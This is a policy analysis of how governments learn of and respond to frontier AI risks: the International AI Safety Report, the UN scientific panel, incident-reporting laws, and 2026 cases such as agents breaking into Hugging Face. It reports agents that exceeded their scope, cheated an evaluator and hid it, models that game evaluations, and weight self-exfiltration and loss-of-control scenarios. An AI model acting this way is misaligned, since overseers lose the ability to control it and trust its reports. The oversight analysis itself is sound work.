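| Several developers' agents in AISI's tests | 25–28 July | AISI, from its own monitoring, on 28 July; OpenAI, from AISI, on 3 August |

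Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. A rule requiring OpenAI to notify victims within a day of discovering an incident would not have helped Hugging Face, which already knew about the break-in.

The attack itself prompted action. OpenAI moved to contain the agents on 20 July and later paused part of its model training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the company, and the European Commission sent its questions about containment in November. All three were responding to an event the victim had made public, so the case provides little evidence about whether a confidential report would have produced the same response.

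In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent entered a portal for Medicare statistics and accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government 84 days later, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly confirmed the break-in about two weeks after that.

The 84 days are counted from the break-in, but OpenAI may not have noticed it until later. If the company knew in June, it waited 12 weeks to tell the government, and a reporting deadline would have helped. If it found out only in early September, it may have reported promptly, and the failure was in its monitoring. In that case, a deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident would have changed nothing.

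On 12 October Narayan cited the Australian incident when he announced that the British government would develop procedures for containing incidents involving AI agents and supporting the people affected. The incident plausibly prompted the announcement, though he could have cited a British case, AISI's own incident in July.

### Two models held back

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision became public on 28 September, the day AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian report on those findings, attributes the decision to the same kind of behaviour that AISI found. AISI's work on the earlier model might have encouraged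 OpenAI to look harder for this fault, but there is no public evidence that it did.

OpenAI could lawfully have released the model in the United States, where no law let an official block it. The Commerce Department could probably have used export controls to keep it from foreigners, and the European Commission has powers over models sold in the EU, but both would first have needed to know about the test results. By mid-November, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra instead of that model.

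Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. On 12 June, the US government directed the company to cut off both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

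The Commerce Department had issued the directive under its export-control powers. This was the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The directive compelled Anthropic to suspend access for foreign users. It did not order the company to cut off Americans, so a company that could tell its customers apart could have kept serving them.

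The finding behind the order came from researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service carries Anthropic's models. They got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one, Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic objected that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It also complained that officials had described the problem only verbally.

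Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks this technique almost every time. The American institute, then named CAISI, reviewed the new safeguards before the department lifted the controls on 30 June. CyberScoop reports that the two sides negotiated for weeks before agreeing on the new protections. Days before the controls ended, the government had let a small group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to GovConWire. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

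Amazon's finding plausibly caused the suspension, since Anthropic had to fix that fault before the government lifted it. But other motives are possible. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) notes that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the directive, and that the Commerce Department never explained its decision. The government treated OpenAI more gently, asking it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Officials may have thought Fable 5 more dangerous than GPT-5.6, or the administration may have been on worse terms with Anthropic.

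Anthropic argued that officials would halt nearly all releases of new frontier models if they held every company to the same standard. Without a published explanation, other developers cannot tell what that standard was or whether their own models would meet it.

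## Does the International AI Safety Report oblige governments to do anything?

As of December 2026, no rule requires a government to read the International AI Safety Report, reply to it or act on it, though about 30 governments nominate experts to advise on it. The report surveys the science of advanced AI as a whole, whereas the warnings that drew a response in 2026 concerned a particular model or incident.

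### How the Report is made

The British government announced the Report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The government said the Report's guiding principles drew on the practice of bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

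The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure for the first report. The chair picks the writers and has the final say on scope and wording. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members they nominate. These advisers meet at least twice during the work on each report and comment on drafts. If they disagree, the chair looks for consensus and then decides. An adviser who still objects can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

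Governments do not approve the Report, whereas they approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. A government that later disputes a sentence in the IPCC summary therefore has to explain why it accepted it. The Report's 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, so any of them could disown a finding. However, neither governments nor companies can strike out a sentence they dislike. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the reviewers in 2026, but the writers decided which comments to accept.

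The rules also bar policy recommendations, but these can be hard to distinguish from findings. When an update on safeguards came out in November 2025, AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* quoted Bengio as calling it essential to "provide clear pathways for appropriate and effective risk management". The writers can keep to the rule by describing what a safeguard achieves and leaving governments to decide whether to require it. Bengio does favour an international agreement on AI, but in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview published with the second edition, he argued for one as a researcher, not as chair.

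The closest thing to a duty applies to the panel's advisers, who "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel's membership. Ministers are not obliged to meet the advisers, and how far the findings get depends on whom each government nominates. In July 2025, Canada's adviser was Mona Nemer, the country's chief science advisor, while Brazil's was a university professor. Australia had not filled its seat.

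### Editions and backers

| Publication | Date | Governments and organisations behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First edition | January 2025 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
| First Key Update, on new capabilities | October 2025 | As for the first edition, which it updates |
| Second Key Update, on safeguards and risk management | November 2025 | As for the first edition, which it updates |
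| Second edition | February 2026 | 29 named countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |

Backing an edition means little more than nominating an adviser. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists China as a backer but not the United States. Bengio confirmed that the US, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second.

Britain has agreed to provide the secretariat only until the participating countries find it a permanent international home, according to the UK government (2025). In 2026 the AI Security Institute shared the work with Mila, the Montréal research institute where Bengio works. No treaty guarantees a third edition, and the British government could stop paying for the report.

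### What the second edition offers a minister

The 2026 International AI Safety Report centers on what it calls the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may lock in measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive proof may leave people exposed. The Report does not resolve the dilemma but tries to ease it by setting out what researchers know and where the gaps are.

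Some warnings in the International AI Safety Report are definite. Reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. Testers may therefore miss a dangerous ability. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

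The International AI Safety Report predicts that safeguards will sometimes fail, so it describes ways for society to absorb the damage and recover, such as strengthening critical infrastructure, building tools that detect AI-generated content, and improving institutions' ability to respond to new threats. These measures are the closest the summary comes to telling governments what to do, and it doesn't specify which ministry should carry them out or by when.

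Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report presents the competing views without merging them into a compromise. On jobs, for example, some economists expect new work to offset the losses, while others expect a large fall in employment and wages. On cyberattacks, the report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. This represents the experts fairly, but a cyber agency still has to decide what to buy while that question is unresolved.

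The International AI Safety Report's range of scenarios for 2030 is the hardest part to use, because the summary gives no probability for any of them. The report says progress could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. It adds that current trends are consistent with continued improvement.

A finance minister might have to decide whether to spend €20 million on a national team for AI emergencies. If AI progress speeds up, the team would prevent €200 million of damage. Otherwise the existing cyber staff would cope without it. The team is worth the money if the chance of a speed-up is greater than 10%. An official who reads "plausible" as 5% would reject the request, while one who reads it as 30% would approve it, and both could cite the same paragraph. The edition also contains forecasts of capabilities, prepared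 with the Forecasting Research Institute, which might help the minister choose a probability. She would still have to work out what a given capability would cost her country.

The range matters less for decisions that make sense whatever happens. The same minister would not need a view on 2030 to approve replacing hospital computers that no longer receive security updates, because criminals are attacking hospitals now.

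Even figures for what AI can do now need careful reading. According to the Report, AI agents can "reliably" complete some coding tasks that would take a person about half an hour. According to the press release, Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), they can complete some tasks that would take several hours. Both can be true if agents nearly always manage the short tasks and only sometimes the long ones. A hospital planning to let an agent maintain its software should use the half-hour figure, but if it is worried about attackers, the longer figure is the better guide because attackers can try again when an attempt fails.

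### No update after the summer

The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025. It therefore contains nothing about Claude Mythos Preview or the break-in at Hugging Face.

The team had introduced Key Updates to deal with this kind of delay. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a page last revised in June 2026, lists two since January 2025. As of December 2026 there was no public record of a third, so the Report's series contains no assessment of the summer's incidents. Bengio may have seen less need for a third update because the UN panel he co-chairs took up the Hugging Face case.

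In February, the International AI Safety Report stated that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, which it defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The later attack on Hugging Face didn't strictly disprove this, because OpenAI contained the agents responsible. But a security official who had read that statement in February could reasonably have put runaway agents near the bottom of their list of risks. The report's warning that models exploit loopholes in evaluations would have been more useful to the official, since the agents in the attack had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

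### Citation and influence

No government appears to have set up a procedure for responding to the Report, and the published rules don't require one. The convention that British ministers reply to parliamentary committees does not cover the Report, even though the British government commissioned it.

Governments circulate and discuss the report. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources has put the 2026 edition on its website and named the Australian adviser and contributors. At the AI summit in India in February 2026, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the British institute's director, Adam Beaumont, joined a public discussion of the report, recorded in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Before the summit, Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect it to produce treaties, but that such events help governments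 coordinate informally.

It is hard to find a law, a piece of official guidance or a national risk assessment that a government says it wrote because of the Report. Even a citation would be weak evidence of influence, because a ministry that had already decided on new rules for laboratories that make DNA to order could add the citation afterwards. Better evidence would be an early draft without the rules, a memo drawing the minister's attention to the chapter on biological risks, and a later draft with the rules. Governments seldom publish such papers, so the Report may have more influence than anyone can trace, particularly in countries where the adviser already works for the government, but any estimate of how much would be a guess.

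### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It adopted the resolution without a vote (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). Under the resolution, the panel issues one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and thematic briefs when it considers them necessary (UN General Assembly, *A/RES/79/325*, 2025).

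The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them after UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel. Its remit excludes military AI. Its findings do not need UN approval, and its secretariat does not direct the scientific work, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

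Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed a larger role for governments, with a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of experts, to combine scientific credibility with political legitimacy. The Assembly instead limited the panel to experts and gave governments a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which receives the annual report. The panel also updates member states on its work up to twice a year and hears their views, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on internet governance.

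The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first output, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, so diplomats had five days to read a report that covers topics from agriculture to child safety. The panel's website offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French.

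The panel also says that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The International AI Safety Report describes nearly the same dilemma. Bengio leads both the panel and the report, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than a minister might assume. He also sits on the EU's scientific panel. The three bodies have different members and rules, but a mistake he made in one could easily recur in the others.

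The panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack on 21 September, ten weeks after the attack. The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. A government could respond to the first problem at once, for instance by inspecting the closed environments in which companies test agents. The second would call for changes to how companies train models, and the panel doubts that safeguards designed today will work on agents that can understand them and plan around them.

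According to the page introducing its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviewed practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power as options and made no recommendations. The panel also did not estimate how likely or how soon a severe loss of control might be. The brief would therefore not help the finance minister decide how to spend €20 million.

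On the day of the brief, UN Secretary-General António Guterres issued a statement of support, and 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", dpa-AFX reported. The brief probably didn't prompt the declaration, since governments rarely negotiate a joint text in a day, and Finland's president and Norway's prime minister had led the work on this one. The drafters may have seen the brief early, but more probably they and the panel were reacting to the same events.

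As of December 2026, neither the UN panel nor the International AI Safety Report reaches the lowest level of the scale, the duty to decide. The resolution requires the panel to report every year and gives its report a fixed audience. The next report will go to the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, but countries can attend without responding to it. The Assembly could not easily change this, because its resolutions on such matters are recommendations to member states. A binding duty to answer the panel would probably need a treaty.

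### Too slow and too general to warn?

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who lead the Report, acknowledged in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article introducing the first Key Update, that the field moves "far too fast for a single annual report". If a third edition appears in early 2027, it will come about half a year after the Hugging Face attack. The UN panel, also a scientific body, was quicker at ten weeks, but that is still slow compared with the six days the British institute took to tell OpenAI about its July incident.

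The harder problem is that their findings are general. The US government's directive on Fable 5 followed a finding about that one model. A finding that AI systems in general can discover software flaws could not have justified the order, because it would have applied equally to every leading developer. Neither body names a model, a fault and the official who should deal with it, so neither gives officials an obvious next step.

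Supporters reply that governments need agreed facts before they can bind themselves. The IPCC is the usual precedent. It published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for rich countries and took effect in 2005. This sequence supports the argument, but it took 15 years, and AI models change from month to month, much faster than the climate was changing in 1990. When the UN's AI panel launched its first report, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, went further and claimed in a UN release that its findings on inequality were now "impossible to set aside", though any government can legally do so.

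The shared facts in the Report could help a regulator in a dispute with a company. Suppose the European Commission ordered a developer to add safeguards against biological misuse, and the developer argued in court that the danger was speculative. The Commission could cite the Report, which advisers from China, India and the EU had all reviewed, to help show that such a danger exists. It would still need test results to show that this developer's model posed the danger. The Report's slowness would do little harm, since the court would not need it for recent developments.

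This defence depends on governments sharing the same facts, and the US government, which has the most direct power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has kept its distance from both bodies. When the UN chose its panel, a representative of the Trump administration said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", according to the Philippine news outlet Inquirer, and complained that the selection had not been transparent. The panel has no such authority, but the objection suggests that its findings may carry little weight in Washington. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that China is building its own World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

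## What should trigger a warning, and do reporting laws react in time?

The International AI Safety Report comes out about once a year, regardless of what happens in between. Incident-reporting laws require a developer to notify a designated office within days of certain events. As of December 2026, the EU and California have such laws for the most capable models, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. But in most of the events that start a deadline, someone has already been harmed.

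### Deadlines in the EU, California and New York

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines in days, but only for developers who sign it. Other developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

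A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The deadline may be shorter for a breach than for a death because a breach could still be spreading.

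The deadline runs from the day the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The first report can leave out the root cause. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signatories must also check sources such as police reports, news stories and social media for incidents that their own monitoring may have missed.

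California's law is the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- harm results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident;
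- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California gives the developer 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law also covers models used only inside a company, so California avoids the EU's dispute over unreleased models. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller developers have the same duty, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

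New York's RAISE Act covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), but its deadline is shorter and can start earlier. Under the Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. A company in California could investigate for weeks before conceding that it had "discovered" an incident, whereas in New York the 72 hours could start before the company was certain.

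| Rules | Report goes to | Normal deadline | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The Code sets no duty |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Review the report |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Review the report and consider passing it to the attorney general |

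Neither state's law sets a deadline for reviewing reports or requires the review to reach a conclusion, so the duty to review is weaker than a duty to decide. California's office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The public can't request the reports and will see only an anonymised annual summary, which California must produce from 2027 and New York from 2028.

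The AI Office also receives some reports about finished applications. Since 27 July 2026, it alone has supervised AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If such a system is high-risk, its maker must report serious incidents directly to the AI Office, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. Article 73 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the authority that receives a report about a high-risk system seven days to take appropriate measures. That is close to a duty to act, but most of the rules on high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. The clause also covers only applications, such as recruitment software, and reports about the underlying models carry no such deadline.

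### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether rules like these catch the incidents they should. The six researchers, five from Arcadia Impact's AI governance taskforce and one from The Future Society, wrote their own framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. It has eight criteria, which an assessor goes through in order:

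1. Did AI help to cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does existing law exclude the subject, as it often does for military uses?
3. Did a model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these requires immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
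5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Do countries need to cooperate to contain it?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

An assessor then escalates the incident, issues an alert so that countries can share information, or discards it as needing no international response. The researchers applied this process to ten cases.

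| Incident | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | Severity, after grouping |
| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users showed signs of serious psychological harm | Escalate | Severity, after grouping |
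| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | A warning sign without severe harm |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |
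| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders, irreversibility |
| A Russian network planted propaganda in chatbots' training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders, irreversibility |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI played an obvious part, and were harder to apply to gradual harm. Gomez and colleagues report that the Grok images and the psychological harm both passed the severity test once the assessors had grouped the individual cases, but that neither reached level 4 in any category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Each scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine these scores. Two of the five escalations therefore depended on the researchers' judgement that the harm was worse than its rating on their scale.

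A walkthrough like this can reveal questions that assessors can't answer, such as whether a user would have become ill without the chatbot, which nobody can establish from one conversation among millions. It can't show that the framework gives the right answers, because the same people wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results. All ten cases were already notable, so the exercise could not measure how often the framework would raise a false alarm over an ordinary software fault. The last two cases also overlap, since both include the same entry on the Russian network from a public incident database. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results and suggest exercises with outside participants.

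They also tested only their own framework. Their criticism of the AI Act and SB 53 is based on their reading of the legal texts, which anyone can check.

### Waiting for harm, and the case of stolen weights

Gomez and colleagues find four faults in the laws, and the most serious is that developers usually do not have to report until someone has been harmed. If a chatbot helps a user make a toxin, the developer may see the conversation and a hospital may later see the patients, but neither has both pieces of evidence. Under a rule that requires confirmed harm, the developer does not have to report the conversation while there is still time to stop the poisoning.

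The researchers borrow the idea for their third criterion from public health. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require countries to report any occurrence of certain diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new strains of human influenza, however few people are ill. For AI, the researchers would reserve the criterion for cases where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

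"Loss of control" needs interpretation, unlike smallpox, which doctors can confirm with a laboratory test. For example, in the study, the espionage campaign triggered immediate escalation, even though human hackers directing a working product do not clearly fit any of the three conditions in the paper's summary of the criterion.

The theft of a model's weights is easier to recognise, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Gomez and colleagues write that SB 53 covers a theft only if it leads to death, bodily injury or property damage. That wording comes from the law's whistleblower section, where it helps define which employees are protected. The reporting requirement is weaker than the researchers thought, because its definition leaves out property damage. If thieves used a stolen model to empty bank accounts, its developer might never have to report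 the theft, unless the losses were large enough to count as a catastrophe.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it causes, but the Code of Practice includes the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" among the cybersecurity breaches that signatories must report within five days, without requiring any further harm. Under the European Commission's glossary, unauthorised access to the weights is enough. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also treats weight theft as a serious incident.

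The Code is better read as requiring signatories to report a theft before any harm follows. A developer could object that the same glossary gives the Act's definitions priority, so that a theft counts only once it has caused one of the harms in Article 3. But the five-day rule would then do little more than shorten the deadlines for harms that the Code lists elsewhere. A developer who has not signed would have to report a theft only if it met the Act's definition, perhaps because the loss of the weights was itself serious harm to property.

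The first version of New York's RAISE Act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions*, went further, requiring developers to report the theft or escape of weights if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of critical harm. On 27 March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that aligned key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must now report a theft only after someone has died or suffered bodily injury. The new office may consider additional reporting requirements under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026), so it could perhaps restore part of the old rule without a new law.

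### Small harms, vague thresholds and harms that never end

Another fault is that the laws treat each incident separately. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. An assessor might rate each image as a moderate harm and so never report any. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is stricter, requiring banks to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

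Gomez and colleagues criticize SB 53's phrase "a single incident". The criticism holds because, although the phrase limits only the definition of catastrophic risk, no other clause lets a developer add incidents together. The Code of Practice partly addresses this by requiring a signatory's report to describe patterns connected to the incident, such as data on near misses, but the developer writes a report only after one incident has qualified on its own.

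The researchers also object to thresholds that nobody can measure. Before a developer can report an infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights, it must list those obligations, decide what would infringe each one and work out how to recognize an infringement in its data. California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are easy to measure but very high. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that causes psychological harm among 10,000 users and meets neither threshold. They don't mention that under SB 53 a single bodily injury is enough to require a report after a theft of model weights or a loss of control. Psychological harm probably doesn't count as bodily injury, though, so their example would still go unreported.

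They prefer DORA's thresholds, which include more than 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses. A bank can find most of these figures in its own records.

The last fault concerns ongoing harms with no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Under the Code, a report should give an incident's start and end dates, but this harm has neither. If a rule required a report whenever such harm existed, one would be due every week indefinitely, and officials would soon stop paying attention.

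Gomez and colleagues suggest copying the way banks monitor fraud. Banks expect some losses and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. If the share of ChatGPT users at risk rose from 0.07% to 0.10%, about 200,000 more people would be at risk, and under this proposal OpenAI would have to report the change. Companies would first need to agree on what to count. Anthropic, for example, has measured how often conversations with Claude could severely "disempower" the user, which only partly overlaps with OpenAI's categories.

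The weakness of this proposal is that a steady number of people at risk would trigger no warning, even if that number were half a million. Individual cases can still qualify for reporting under the present rules because the Code counts serious harm to mental health. Signatories have 15 days to report it.

### Thresholds based on what a model can do

A trigger can also depend on a model's abilities. The developer tests whether the model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, and must respond if it could, even if nobody has tried. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes three such schemes: Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" categories, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. When a model crosses a threshold, the company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's finding in August 2026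 that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the critical level would not, on its own, have been a reportable incident under SB 53.

The developer sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its model has crossed it. SB 53 gives this arrangement some legal force by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they define and assess their thresholds, and to comply with it. But the law sets no minimum standard, and a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could raise a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the release date, so a careful reader might notice signs of the change before the developer explains it.

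New York has the same 30-day rule, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. State senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill in May 2026 to set minimum standards for these frameworks, and LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) lists it as in committee.

Governments learn about AI models' abilities separately from incident reports. California and New York both require large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers can choose another reasonable schedule in California, but New York's office has to agree to it. EU signatories also set their own risk levels, but must give the AI Office an unredacted report on each model by the time it goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the office accepts an interim version. None of these rules guarantees that officials will hear about a dangerous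 ability before customers can use it.

Companies can also weaken what they have committed to do after a model crosses a threshold. Semafor reported in February 2026, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mengesha describes the policies as containing firm commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, but that description no longer fits Anthropic.

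Mengesha mainly objects that each policy covers only one company's decisions. If a model copied itself to outside servers but could not improve itself further, cloud companies, regulators and rival developers would all have to respond, and he finds no explicit trigger or plan for this. He attributes the gap to incentives, since everyone benefits from preparation but the burden falls on whoever prepares. He also cites climate experiments in which groups stopped contributing to a common defence when they did not know the threshold for catastrophe.

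Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the registry would look for gaps, and a company that failed to act as promised might forfeit a bond. The idea is untested, and he expects companies to resist it because written triggers reduce their flexibility. But even with an imperfect plan on file, a cloud provider would know whom to call.

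### One intrusion under each set of rules

In this invented case, a large developer called Marl discovers on Wednesday 3 March 2027 that an agent running on its commercial model has entered a Danish hotel chain's server and opened some files. Marl finds no sign of damage. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and its model is above the threshold in California and New York.

In the EU, Marl's lawyers could argue either way about whether the intrusion was a serious incident. The Code's list of serious breaches includes cyberattacks, which would make a report due by Monday 8 March. On the narrow reading, an intrusion that harmed nobody isn't a serious incident. If the files contained guests' personal data, the agent may have infringed obligations that protect a fundamental right, and Marl would have to report by 18 March even on that reading. Otherwise the intrusion might count as a near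 miss. Marl would then have to update its report on the model if the near miss undermined its case that the risks were acceptable, but the Code allows a "reasonable" time for this.

In California, Marl has to report only if the agent deceived it, so an open break-in would not count. If the agent had disguised its activity in the logs, Marl would have to decide whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If so, its report would be due by 18 March. New York's rule is the same except that Marl would have 72 hours to report.

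The original New York law would probably have applied to the intrusion, because it covered a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user" if the behavior was evidence of increased risk. Marl would have had 72 hours to notify the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Counsel Stack. Under Gomez and colleagues' framework, the case would probably produce an alert as a near miss, or an escalation if the assessors thought Marl had lost control of the agent.

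The EU's scientific panel could send a qualified alert on suspicion alone, but its members would first have to hear about the intrusion. The hotel chain might not hear about it either, because the incident-reporting rules of the EU, California and New York require reports to officials but do not require Marl to tell the company whose server its agent entered.

### Early false alarms and late true ones

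An earlier trigger produces more false alarms. Suppose AI agents cause 1,010 strange events in a year, and ten of them will lead to serious damage unless someone intervenes. A sensitive trigger catches nine of the ten but also flags 50 of the 1,000 harmless events. The receiving office gets 59 reports, and about six in seven are false alarms. A trigger that waits for confirmed damage produces ten correct reports, but they arrive too late to prevent the damage.

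If an official needs two days to check each report, the 59 reports take up about half of one person's working year, a small amount of work for a chance to stop nine serious incidents. But if each report automatically took a model off the market, the same trigger would suspend 50 harmless models, so a sensitive trigger makes sense only when the first consequence is mild. Mengesha warns that false alarms also damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards.

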